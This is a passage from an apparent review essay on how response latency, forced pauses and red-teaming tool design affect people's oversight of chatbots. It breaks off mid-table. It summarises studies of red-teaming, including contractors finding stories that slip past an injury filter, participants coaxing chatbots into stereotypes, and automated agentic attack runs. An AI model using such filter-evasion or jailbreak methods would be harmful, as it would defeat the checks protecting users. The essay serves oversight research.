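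The researchers found a similar loss in WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT models. People there used one chatbot at a time for their own purposes and did not vote on answers. They sent another message after 39% of 4.4 million replies, and this share fell by roughly one percentage point each time the wait doubled. But the drop was uneven, with most of it coming between the fastest replies and slightly slower ones, unlike on compar:IA. Using the congestion method, the researchers also found a clear loss for GPT-3.5 models but none for the newer GPT-4-class models.

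These losses are compatible with the steady number of prompts that Tan and colleagues found. Their participants had to finish assigned tasks to be paid, while users of compar:IA and WildChat could leave at any time. An experiment with 240 people would also be unlikely to detect a change of one or two percentage points.

When the server was busy, some people probably gave up on follow-up questions they would otherwise have asked. People also stop asking when they have what they need, but a busy server is unlikely to make answers more satisfying. In oversight, the unasked questions could be the ones that matter most. For example, if a bot promises a refund only after the third complaint, an overseer who stops testing after the first will miss it.

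### Whether waiting earns credit

The two studies changed different parts of the wait.

| Comparison | What changed | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Time before the first word; the text then streamed at a fixed speed | Answers from one model, rated at the end of the session | More thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, stored answers | Whether the text streamed or appeared at once | Two answers side by side | The answer shown at once usually lost |
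| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Time until the last word of a streamed answer | Two answers side by side | No detectable gain for the slower answer |

The compar:IA site shows the two answers only once both models have begun to write. If one model is slow to start, the visitor waits equally long for both answers, so the delay gives neither an obvious advantage in the vote. The votes therefore provide little evidence about the kind of delay that Tan and colleagues tested.

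The range of waits differed too. In the experiment, all of the gain in perceived thoughtfulness came between 2 and 9 seconds, and waiting 20 seconds added nothing. New answers on compar:IA took a median of 20 seconds to finish. The experiment's waits ended at the first word, so the figures are not directly comparable, but visitors to compar:IA may mostly have been comparing slow answers with slower ones. People could also find an answer more thoughtful without preferring it; longer waits in the experiment did not increase trust.

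People may distrust an answer that arrives suspiciously fast but give no extra credit for delay beyond what seems normal, which would fit all three results. No experiment has yet tested this by varying both the delay before the first word and the streaming of the text.

### Competence, visible work and ease of reading

compar:IA's designers had expected fast answers to have an advantage, because speed might make a model seem fluent and reliable. There is some evidence for this from other kinds of AI output. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven experiments with 1,928 people. In one, participants imagined working in sales and received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm, with a description of how quickly each forecast had arrived. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the algorithm's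 slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its fast ones (4.69 against 4.91). For the colleague they did the opposite, and by much more (4.85 against 3.34).

People assumed both the colleague and the algorithm had put more effort into slow forecasts. But most thought forecasting was difficult for a person and easy for an algorithm, and the algorithm's extra effort did not make its forecasts seem better. In two smaller experiments, Efendić and colleagues told participants that some predictions were difficult because little information was available. Participants then rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, though the researchers did not find this effect for algorithms alone.

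In the last experiment, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 English football matches and chose three that would earn them a small bonus if correct. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the league, than among British participants. An overseer testing a model on an unfamiliar subject may likewise rely more on superficial cues such as speed.

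Speed does not seem to signal competence on compar:IA, where answers that appeared at once lost and visitors called them incorrect more often. People may think writing a good answer is harder for a machine than forecasting sales, though that hardly applies to naming the capital of France. Another difference is that participants in the forecasting and football experiments read how long a prediction had taken, without having to wait for it or watch it appear.

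A second explanation is that people value work they can see. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for flights on a mock travel website that always returned the same results. Some people saw only a progress bar while they waited. Others also saw which sites the software was searching and the fares it was finding. Those who saw this apparent work rated the service as more valuable (5.36 against 4.96 out of 7). Longer waits tended to lower the ratings.

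In a second experiment, 118 people each used two such websites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait for 30 or 60 seconds. Both websites returned identical flights.

| Share preferring the slower website | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Work visible during the wait | 62% | 63% |
| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

Streaming exists to let people start reading sooner, but it also makes an answer look like work in progress. The labor illusion would explain both main results from compar:IA's votes, since instant display removes the visible work and congestion slows it without adding to it. The illusion fits the experiment by Tan and colleagues less well. Their participants saw only a pulsing cursor during the initial wait, which is closer to a progress bar, but longer waits still raised the ratings for thoughtfulness.

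When people can see work being done, the work itself sometimes improves. In the food service experiments described in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (2017), customers and staff could watch each other. Customers reported 22% higher quality, but the staff also worked faster, so the customers were partly responding to better service. A stored chatbot answer, by contrast, does not improve when someone watches it appear.

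The third explanation is that text may be easier to follow when it appears gradually, while a sudden block invites skimming. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on AI writing tools in which people gave slightly higher quality ratings to text that appeared a little faster than they would normally read. On compar:IA, the estimated penalty for instant display was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. The larger penalty for long answers fits this explanation, but the estimates are imprecise, and a direct test found no reliable trend with length. Streaming also seems unlikely to make a one-line answer much easier to read.

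The existing data can't show whether people rate suddenly displayed answers lower because they see less work being done or because the text is harder to read. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which everyone sees the same text on the same schedule, but half are told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If telling people this makes them rate sudden answers less harshly, they were probably judging effort. Researchers could also ask participants to judge specific claims, already known to be true or false, before asking for an overall opinion. That would show whether the display changes what people believe or only the reasons they give for a vote.

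The two explanations call for different remedies. If overseers are making a mistaken inference about effort, explaining how the display works may be enough. But if they skim text that appears all at once, they may miss things in it, and that explanation would not help them read more closely.

### Comparing models served at different speeds

The two studies show that timing changes people's opinions of answers and their willingness to continue. Neither asked people to predict what a model would do with new inputs, so they leave open whether timing makes an overseer's mental model more or less accurate. But overseers often have to choose between two versions of a system, and a biased opinion is already a problem for that choice.

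Suppose an overseer compares the current customer-service bot with a proposed replacement, using a testing tool that loads the current bot's replies from a file to save money and generates the replacement's replies live. The results from compar:IA suggest that the overseer will tend to prefer the replacement, and may describe the saved replies as less complete even if the bots are equally good. Hiding the bots' names would not prevent this, since visitors to compar:IA did not know which models they were judging either.

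The tool could instead wait until both replies are complete, then display them in the same way. This would also hide differences in speed between a quick model and a slow reasoning model. Designers sometimes add waits to make people check an answer more carefully, but this one is meant to make the comparison fair. If the organization also cares how long customers wait, it can measure that separately.

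Overseers who test each model live and stop when they like may have shorter conversations with the slower one and find fewer of the faults that appear only after several messages. The slower model would then look safer because people had tested it less. Equal display does not solve this problem, but overseers could avoid it by deciding in advance to send each model the same number of messages per conversation.

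## Delays added on purpose to improve checking

Designers who add a wait on purpose hope it will help people get better at telling right AI output from wrong. A wait can also make people find an answer more thoughtful, even when the model did no extra work.

Suppose an overseer approves replies drafted by a customer-service bot, and 10 of every 100 drafts wrongly promise a refund. If a forced pause lowers the approval rate by 20 percentage points for good and bad drafts alike, it stops two more bad drafts but also holds back 18 good ones. The overseer has become more suspicious but no better at spotting bad drafts. A test of forced pauses therefore has to measure how people handle good output as well as bad.

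### Good and bad algorithms

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this idea in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. The researchers were interested in serious decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole, but they used a simple task in which people made visual estimates with an algorithm's advice. The algorithm was slower for some participants than for others. The researchers judged how well people assessed the algorithm by how far they followed it, since someone who assesses algorithms well should rely on a good one and discount a bad one.

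In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Park (2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less" when the algorithm was slower. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate, and to compare the two.

Neither a general liking for slow algorithms nor the general distrust of them that Efendić and colleagues found can explain this pattern. A general liking would make people follow the bad algorithms more too. But this argument depends on the results for both good and bad algorithms, and the result for bad ones is weaker. Without it, the pattern would look much like people taking delay as a sign of deliberation. An employee approving a bot's replies also has a different problem, since the bot is usually right and the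 employee has to notice when it is wrong.

### Three designs for cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgment and prompt a more careful one. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the right ingredient to remove.

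Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- In the waiting design, a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.
- In the first-answer design, people chose their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- In the on-request design, the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

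| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people who used them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. The averages give a rough estimate that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Some of the improvement on wrong suggestions may therefore have come from people trusting every suggestion less.

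Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. This is weak evidence that making people wait works as well as making them answer first, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw three wrong suggestions.

On average, users rated the forcing designs only modestly worse. They found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a 5-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. However, people tended to handle the AI's wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organization that chose its oversight tools by user ratings could end up with the ones that let the most errors through.

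Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In that group, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, but both groups' rates dropped by about a quarter. There is better evidence of unequal benefits on a stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the first group's score on this measure rose from 2% to 11%, and the second group's only from 3% to 6%.

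Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias those recommendations caused.

### Thinking time, interruption and annoyance

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment could have affected people's responses in three ways. It gave them time to study the meal and perhaps form their own answer before the suggestion appeared. It may have broken a habit of clicking "yes". It may also have irritated some people into rejecting suggestions they would otherwise have accepted.

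Changing when the wait occurs helps separate the first two effects. A wait before the advice gives people time to form their own answer. If they have already answered, a wait after the advice can only make them reconsider. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested both kinds of wait with science questions. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and made a final choice. They learned the correct answer after each question and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

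When a person's trust was above 8, the tool showed the AI's answer, asked the person to consider it carefully, and blocked the final choice for 10 seconds. This reduced over-reliance. When trust was below 5, the tool showed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's answer to encourage people to take good advice more seriously, but this made little difference.

The first result suggests that a pause can interrupt automatic acceptance of advice even when people already have their own answer. It does not show that a pause works better after the advice than before it, because the two pauses were used at different levels of trust and for different purposes. The reminder to think carefully might also have worked without the pause. A cleaner experiment would randomly place the same 10-second pause before or after the advice, with and without the reminder, regardless of the person's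 level of trust.

To test whether a delay helps by giving people time to think, researchers could hide the question during the wait for half the participants. If over-reliance falls only when people can see the question, they are probably using the time to work on it. If it falls equally in both groups, and acceptance of correct advice falls too, the cause is more likely annoyance or general suspicion. Frustration ratings would help but aren't enough, because a design can irritate people and still improve their judgment.

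Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may matter most when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people with plenty of time over-relied on the advice to a similar degree whether they saw it before or after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first decided faster and over-relied more. An overseer with a long queue of drafts to approve is closer to the people under time pressure.

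### Waiting compared with working

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating a wait from the thinking it is supposed to encourage. In their study, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day workweek, using four summaries of evidence. In one group, the AI would not write text for people until their own draft stated a position and gave an argument for it. In a time-matched group, this feature was set to unlock after the same number of minutes it had taken to unlock for a member of the first group, whatever the person had written. Both groups could talk to a tutoring version of the chatbot from the start. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI.

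Everyone then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages based on the same summaries. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that did not follow from it. People who had been required to write first finished this task faster than the time-matched group and were about equally good at spotting flawed passages. They were also better at saying what kind of flaw a passage had, but this was measured only for flaws people had caught, so the difference may partly reflect which flaws each group caught. Across all four groups, people caught 49% of the flawed passages.

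The time-matched group is a clever control, but it did not work as planned. The researchers recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random. Of its 94 members, 34 submitted their essays without getting the unlock, 14 of them because a software timer stopped after 20 minutes. Among the 60 who did get it, 16 still had an empty draft at that moment, so the delay did not ensure that people would start writing before they saw the AI's text.

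### After the friction is gone

If forced effort teaches people to check AI output, they should still do better after the tool stops forcing them. The essay experiment offers limited support for this idea. People who had to write first worked faster on the later task, but they did not clearly catch more errors.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for lasting benefits among programming students. It compared seven ways of making them work with AI-written code before using it, such as retyping it, reordering scrambled lines or fixing errors the AI had inserted. In "Lead-and-Reveal", students said what the program should do next before the AI showed each line. In "Trace-and-Predict", they stepped through the code and predicted the values of its variables.

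In the first experiment, 82 students practiced with one technique or with none, then wrote similar programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group scored 58% on average, compared with 32% for students who had received the code without any technique. With about ten students per group, this difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 42 students used the plain version and improved versions of the two most promising techniques.

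| Second experiment | Code shown immediately | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the practice task | 471 s | 857 s | 1,251 s |
| Later score without AI | 58% | 55% | 64% |
| Correlation between confidence and later score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The later scores did not differ significantly, and Lead-and-Reveal was no longer ahead. Kazemitabaar and colleagues emphasize that it gave students a more accurate sense of their own ability, because only its correlation, 0.26, was significant (p = .017). But that correlation is weak, and they do not report testing whether it was higher than the other two. The p-value also fits 84 observations instead of 42, which suggests that the analysis counted each student's two test programs separately. With one observation per student, the p-value would be about .10.

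All the AI-written code was meant to be correct, apart from the errors inserted for one technique, so the experiments provide little evidence about catching an AI's real mistakes. In the first experiment, students who received the code immediately ran it 3.9 times on average before moving on, while those who had used Trace-and-Predict ran it 0.6 times. The Trace-and-Predict students had already watched the code run on an example, so running it less may have been sensible. But a required check can replace the checks people would have made for themselves, and the example the tool chooses may not expose a fault.

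### A pause before a verdict and a delay after every probe

In the experiments on estimates, meals and science questions, people received advice and then judged it. They could not send another question to learn more, so a delay took up their time without reducing the evidence they had. When an overseer is still probing a bot, a delay also reduces the evidence, because the overseer can send fewer questions in the same amount of time.

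An overseer with half an hour who spends 20 seconds on each probe can make 90 probes if the bot replies immediately. A single 30-second pause before the final verdict reduces that to 88, and a 30-second delay after every probe reduces it to 36. If the bot makes a false promise in 2% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one is 83% with 88 probes and 52% with 36. Each remaining probe would have to be much more informative to make up for the lost ones. Puzzle players planned better when the software locked them out after each move, but they already knew the rules.

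Constant friction also leads people to look for ways around it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with six chatbots that each made every exchange harder in a different way. One hid its answers and revealed them for only 15 seconds at a time. A participant who kept losing the text before they finished reading it called this "a waste of time". The researchers had also tried long delays before answers, but dropped them because they seemed punitive in a quick back-and-forth.

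With all six chatbots Chen and Gero studied, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. Asking people to draft their own response before seeing the chatbot's raised frustration less than a third as much as the 15-second timer did. Some people adapted to the timer by requesting shorter answers. When another chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded them with strings of repeated letters. Chen and Gero did not measure whether these constraints helped people catch errors. An overseer under similar constraints might run shorter test conversations.

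A testing tool could ask the overseer to predict each reply while the model is producing it, which would give some of the benefit of a first answer without an artificial delay. The overseer might enter "refuses, 80% sure" and then see the reply as soon as it is ready. The predictions would also create a record of the overseer's calibration. None of these experiments tested such a tool. Trace-and-Predict is the nearest equivalent, and it took students more than two and a half times as long as receiving the code, without a reliable gain. Asking for a prediction on one probe in five would limit the extra time and still show the overseer where their picture of the bot is wrong.

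## Feedback speed in red-teaming tools

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave, consists almost entirely of probing, so a delay after each probe should matter more than in a task that ends with a single verdict. The overseer guesses at a weakness, writes an input to test the guess, reads the result and revises the guess. For example, an overseer who suspects that a customer-service bot gives in to persistent customers might play one who complains three times. If the bot promises a refund, the overseer can try two complaints, or three polite ones, to see what made the difference. If the bot refuses, the overseer has to decide whether the guess was wrong or the test was poor.

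Latency directly affects only the wait between writing the input and reading the result, but it could change the other steps too. Quick replies let the red-teamer test unlikely guesses without losing much time, but they also make it easy to stop guessing and keep rewording one message until the model fails.

No study appears to have varied feedback latency in a red-teaming tool. Tan and colleagues came closest by varying the wait for a chatbot's answers, but their participants were doing ordinary writing tasks, not looking for failures. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and listed thirteen ways their instructions differ. The list includes limits on total time, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, but not the wait for each result. The evidence on speed is therefore indirect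 and comes from studies that changed something else about the tool or only watched people work.

### Minutes per failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, timed how long people took to find failures in a system that continued short stories. A filter scored each continuation and was supposed to reject any in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for text that described an injury but scored low enough to pass.

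To help them, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed possible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. The score updated in real time as the contractor edited. The researchers also retrained the filter on the failures people had found, a method called adversarial training, and compared search times for the original and retrained filters.

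| Average time to find one failure (95% interval) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Filter after adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the average search time by about a third for the original filter and two-fifths for the retrained one. Contractors also said the task was much more frustrating without the tool.

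These figures measure how fast people found failures, not how well they understood the filter. A contractor could pick replacements from the top of each list without knowing why the filter missed the result. Ziegler and colleagues noted that contractors who spent a whole day on one version of the filter had a chance to learn its weaknesses. But the researchers did not test whether contractors learned them, for instance by asking them to predict the scores of new texts.

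The tool could do much of the work of a search. In one search with a published record, a story's score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. Twice, a manual edit raised the score, and the tool's suggestions then lowered it by more than 90%. The person may have made those edits to keep the story coherent, so they don't prove that the person had a poor mental model, but the search could clearly succeed without a good one.

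The experiment doesn't show that low latency caused the gain either. The plain interface from earlier in the project also let contractors check the score, so the highlighting and suggestions probably caused most of the gain. Each list of replacements in effect gave contractors the results of many probes they would otherwise have made one at a time. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers could keep the suggestions and delay the score by ten seconds after each edit.

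Minutes per failure can also be a misleading measure of good red-teaming. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, in which the text only implied an injury. One of the researchers, using the same tool, spent about an hour and found a text in which a character unmistakably died. The researcher took longer per failure than the contractors but found a more serious one. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers' different rules of thumb for searching. The tool gave both the same feedback at the same speed, so what people found also depended on their own ideas about how to search.

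Longer search times after a fix are encouraging, but they don't show that a system is safe. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the project originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as its makers could tell. Adversarial training didn't eliminate failures, but it made them harder to find, and those that remained tended to be milder. An overseer who needs twice as long to break a bot after rewording its instructions may have fixed the underlying problem, or may just have run out of ideas.

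### Learning after a first success

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) watched 20 beginners learn to red-team. The participants were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many employers and acquaintances regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce stereotypes about people like themselves, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

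Most people struggled at first, then developed more sophisticated strategies soon after their first success. Kim and colleagues report that success rates improved too, but this is partly true by definition. Every attempt before the first success is a failure, so a person's success rate rises from zero at that point even if they have learned nothing. The change in the prompts is better evidence of learning. One participant described repeatedly going back to the example prompts, unsure how the chatbot would respond, before getting "the hang of it".

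What participants learned is less clear. They often reused a successful prompt with different details, and one person did this in five of eight attempts. This is a sensible way to collect failures and could show how far a weakness extends, but it may teach participants little about the rest of the model's behavior.

Some participants also wrongly took the chatbot's insults as the hidden opinion of society, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A chatbot's training data does contain real prejudice, but these participants had worked hard to get the most prejudiced answers they could. Such answers are poor evidence of what most people think, or even of how the chatbot usually responds. Similarly, an overseer who finally gets a bot to promise a refund may overestimate how often it does so with ordinary customers.

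Participants said the session made them more aware of how easily people can manipulate AI systems. That may well be true, but the study had no control group and did not test their predictions. Participants' distress also rose sharply during the session, and five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. A faster tool could expose people to more harmful text in the same amount of time, which is a reason to limit sessions by the amount of such text as well as by time.

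*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more experience. In its tool, the red-teamer describes an imaginary user, and the software rewrites a test prompt to suit that person. The red-teamer can then edit the result or ask for more suggestions. Eleven practitioners who test generative AI at work used the tool for about half an hour, after two ten-minute sessions with simpler methods.

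Practitioners who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successes (r = .79), while those who described more imaginary users had fewer (r = −.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another, who described more users than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues conclude that refining a prompt seems more productive than describing more users.

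This may be right, but each edit is also another chance to succeed, so people who make more edits should have more successes even if refining a prompt has no special advantage. Time spent describing users also leaves less time for editing. The correlations are imprecise because only 11 people took part, and Deng and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for later work. They also counted successes without checking whether these revealed different weaknesses. Several practitioners said they found the software's suggestions most valuable when they had started repeating themselves, which suggests that even professionals get stuck on one idea.

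The pace of work in both studies suggests that a few seconds of delay would have made little difference. The practitioners averaged 17 actions, such as editing a prompt or describing a user, in about 50 minutes, or one every three minutes. The Korean participants averaged about four attempts of nearly seven messages each, or one message every 100 seconds. If ten of those seconds were waiting, cutting the wait to two seconds would allow only about 9% more messages. Thinking aloud also slowed the practitioners, and documenting each attempt slowed the Korean participants. Speed probably matters more in a tool like Redwood's, where a probe can be a single click.

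### Thirty minutes without a failure

Red-teamers often finish a session without finding anything and have to decide how much that means. Suppose an overseer has 30 minutes to test a bot and spends 20 seconds thinking about each probe. The overseer can make about 81 probes if the wait for each response is 2 seconds, but only about 16 if it is 90 seconds.

If the bot fails independently with probability *p* on each probe, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* probes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

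upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 3.6% with 81 clean results and about 17% with 16, so the faster tool seems to support a much stronger conclusion from the same half hour.

However, this calculation assumes that the probes are independent, and quick probes often aren't. Suppose the overseer has nine ideas and tries each in nine slightly different wordings. If the bot handles one wording of a complaint well, it will probably handle the next one well too, so the second result adds little. Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for this problem. If the probes come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent probes is roughly

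*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

| Probes with no failures | Equivalent independent probes | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 81 unrelated probes | 81 | 3.6% |
| 9 ideas in 9 wordings each, correlation 0.5 | about 16 | 17% |
| 9 ideas in 9 wordings each, always the same result within an idea | 9 | 28% |
| 16 unrelated probes | 16 | 17% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 81 quick probes provide no more information than 16 unrelated ones, so the faster tool has no advantage. If the wording never matters, the overseer with the fast tool has learned less than a colleague who waited 90 seconds each time and tried 16 different ideas. The real correlation will vary from bot to bot, and a slow tool doesn't guarantee variety either. But when rewording a message takes less effort than thinking of a new idea, people may drift toward rewording without deciding to, as the theory of soft constraints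 would predict. An overseer who sees "81 tests, 0 failures" could easily become overconfident.

Small variations are still useful after a bot has failed, because changing one detail at a time is a good way to find out why. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that supports this. They argue that developers can now change a model's instructions in seconds, but that testing the change properly is still slow, so people patch one failure and check a few examples. When a user marks a reply as wrong and explains why, the tool generates several similar cases for the user to label and adds them to a permanent set of tests for later versions of the instructions. In a study with 16 people, users of this tool built larger test sets and changed the model's behavior more consistently than users of a simpler one. Because the generated cases resemble the original failure, they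 help show where it begins and ends, but they can't show how common it is.

The upper bound also requires representative probes, drawn at random from the messages the bot will actually receive. Red-teamers instead design their prompts to provoke failures, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes. These prompts may be harder than ordinary messages, but that implies a lower failure rate with real customers only if the prompts test the kinds of failure those customers could trigger. For example, eighty-one devious refund requests don't test whether the bot gives out other customers' addresses.

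In the filter study, deliberate searching revealed an improvement that random sampling missed. Ziegler and colleagues had contractors label about 100,000 ordinary story continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final filters each missed two of these. The researchers estimated that about 3 in 100,000 of the continuations that the original system let through would contain an injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 after training, a difference too small to be reliable. But contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and twice as long in the final one. Their searches could not show that failures were rare in ordinary use.

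Faster replies alone won't make it practical to measure failures this rare by hand. To bring the upper bound down to 3 in 100,000, an overseer would need about 100,000 representative probes without a failure. At 22 seconds each, the probes would take over 600 hours. The overseer would also have to start again after any change to the bot's instructions, because the new version might fail where the old one didn't.

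### When software runs the probes

Software can send thousands of probes without waiting for a person to think between them. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that this cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the system they describe. A person types a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the methods, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the results. In a test of Meta's Llama Scout model, Dheekonda and colleagues report 7,727 trials in about three hours, or one every 1.4 seconds. At 22 seconds per probe, a person would need about 47 hours to send as many.

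The "weeks" in their claim are an estimate of how long people spend building such tests with existing software; they did not time a human team on the same task. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choices with those of experts, and that a full assessment would take days, not hours. The 7,727 trials covered 68 goals, an average of 114 trials per goal, and some methods worked by repeatedly refining a prompt, so the number of trials greatly overstates the number of independent tests.

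The person in this test only described goals and reviewed results. This could be a better way to learn how often a bot fails than probing by hand, since the summary includes the count. But an overseer who reads only a summary doesn't make guesses and find out they were wrong. Skipping that work could mean they learn less, as in the puzzle experiment with grayed-out buttons.

A summary can also contain errors that are visible only in the detailed results. Dheekonda and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 85%, but they classify only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full successes. Another 20 were partial successes, and the model refused in the other 253.

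The published counts suggest an explanation. The system recorded 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, or 85%. Of these findings, 421 had medium or higher severity, which matches the number of full and partial successes combined, and the other 152 had low severity. If each attack produced at most one finding, the 85% figure includes 152 attacks that the model refused. A manager who saw only that figure would think the model far easier to break than the detailed results indicate.

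The detailed results may also contain errors, because another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can report problems that don't exist or exaggerate their severity. Their system lets people correct individual judgments and then recalculates the totals. This is useful, but someone has to read the conversations to make corrections, which uses up some of the time that automation saved.

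Results also depend on how people word the task. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacker and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. If an overseer sees the bot's failure rate drop from one month to the next, the bot may have improved, or a colleague may have added a definition of the harm to the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, and point out that instructions also limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

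None of these studies tested whether people predict a model's behavior better after probing it themselves or after reading a summary. Researchers could give three groups half an hour with the same bot. The first would get quick replies to its probes, the second would get slow ones, and the third would read the results of an automated run instead. Everyone would then predict the bot's replies to the same new customer messages and state their confidence. The third group might well do best on common types of message and worst on types that the automated run left out. It would be especially useful to know whether they were less confident about the omitted types.

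## Editing or steering a model and seeing the effect at once

Red-teamers change only what they send to a model, but other tools let an overseer correct what the model has learned or adjust its internal state, and show the new behavior within seconds. Such direct manipulation ought to be a good way to learn what causes the model's behavior, because the overseer makes one change and sees what follows. Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that manipulating a system builds understanding better than an explanation does, but the paper is a design proposal without a user study. The best measurements of users' understanding come from a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot.

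### Correcting an email sorter

In interactive machine learning, a user corrects a model's mistakes, the model retrains on the corrections, and the user checks the new predictions. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, a system of this kind that also shows the reasons for each prediction (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. In their experiment, the folders were hockey and baseball, and the system started with five labeled messages in each and 1,185 unsorted ones.

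EluciDebug sorts messages by their words. It estimates how likely a word is to appear in a folder as

probability = (*p* + *F*) ÷ (total of *p* and *F* over all the words it uses)

Here *F* is how often the word has appeared in the folder's labeled messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1. Users could change *p* by dragging a bar. Suppose the classifier uses ten words that have appeared 40 times in total in the hockey folder, including two appearances of "Stanley". The estimate for "Stanley" is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. If a user raises *p* for "Stanley" to 6, the estimate becomes 8 ÷ 55, or about 15%, and the classifier treats the word as stronger evidence of hockey.

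Users could also add words, remove them, label whole messages, and undo any number of changes to the words. Predictions updated in real time. Arrows showed whether the classifier's confidence in each message had gone up or down, and a gray background marked messages that had just switched folders. When users typed a new word, they could see how many messages contained it before adding it.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full tool, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone then took a written test about a similar classifier that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. The test asked how it would sort 12 new messages, and why. A researcher who did not know which tool each person had used scored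 the reasons.

| Average score | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
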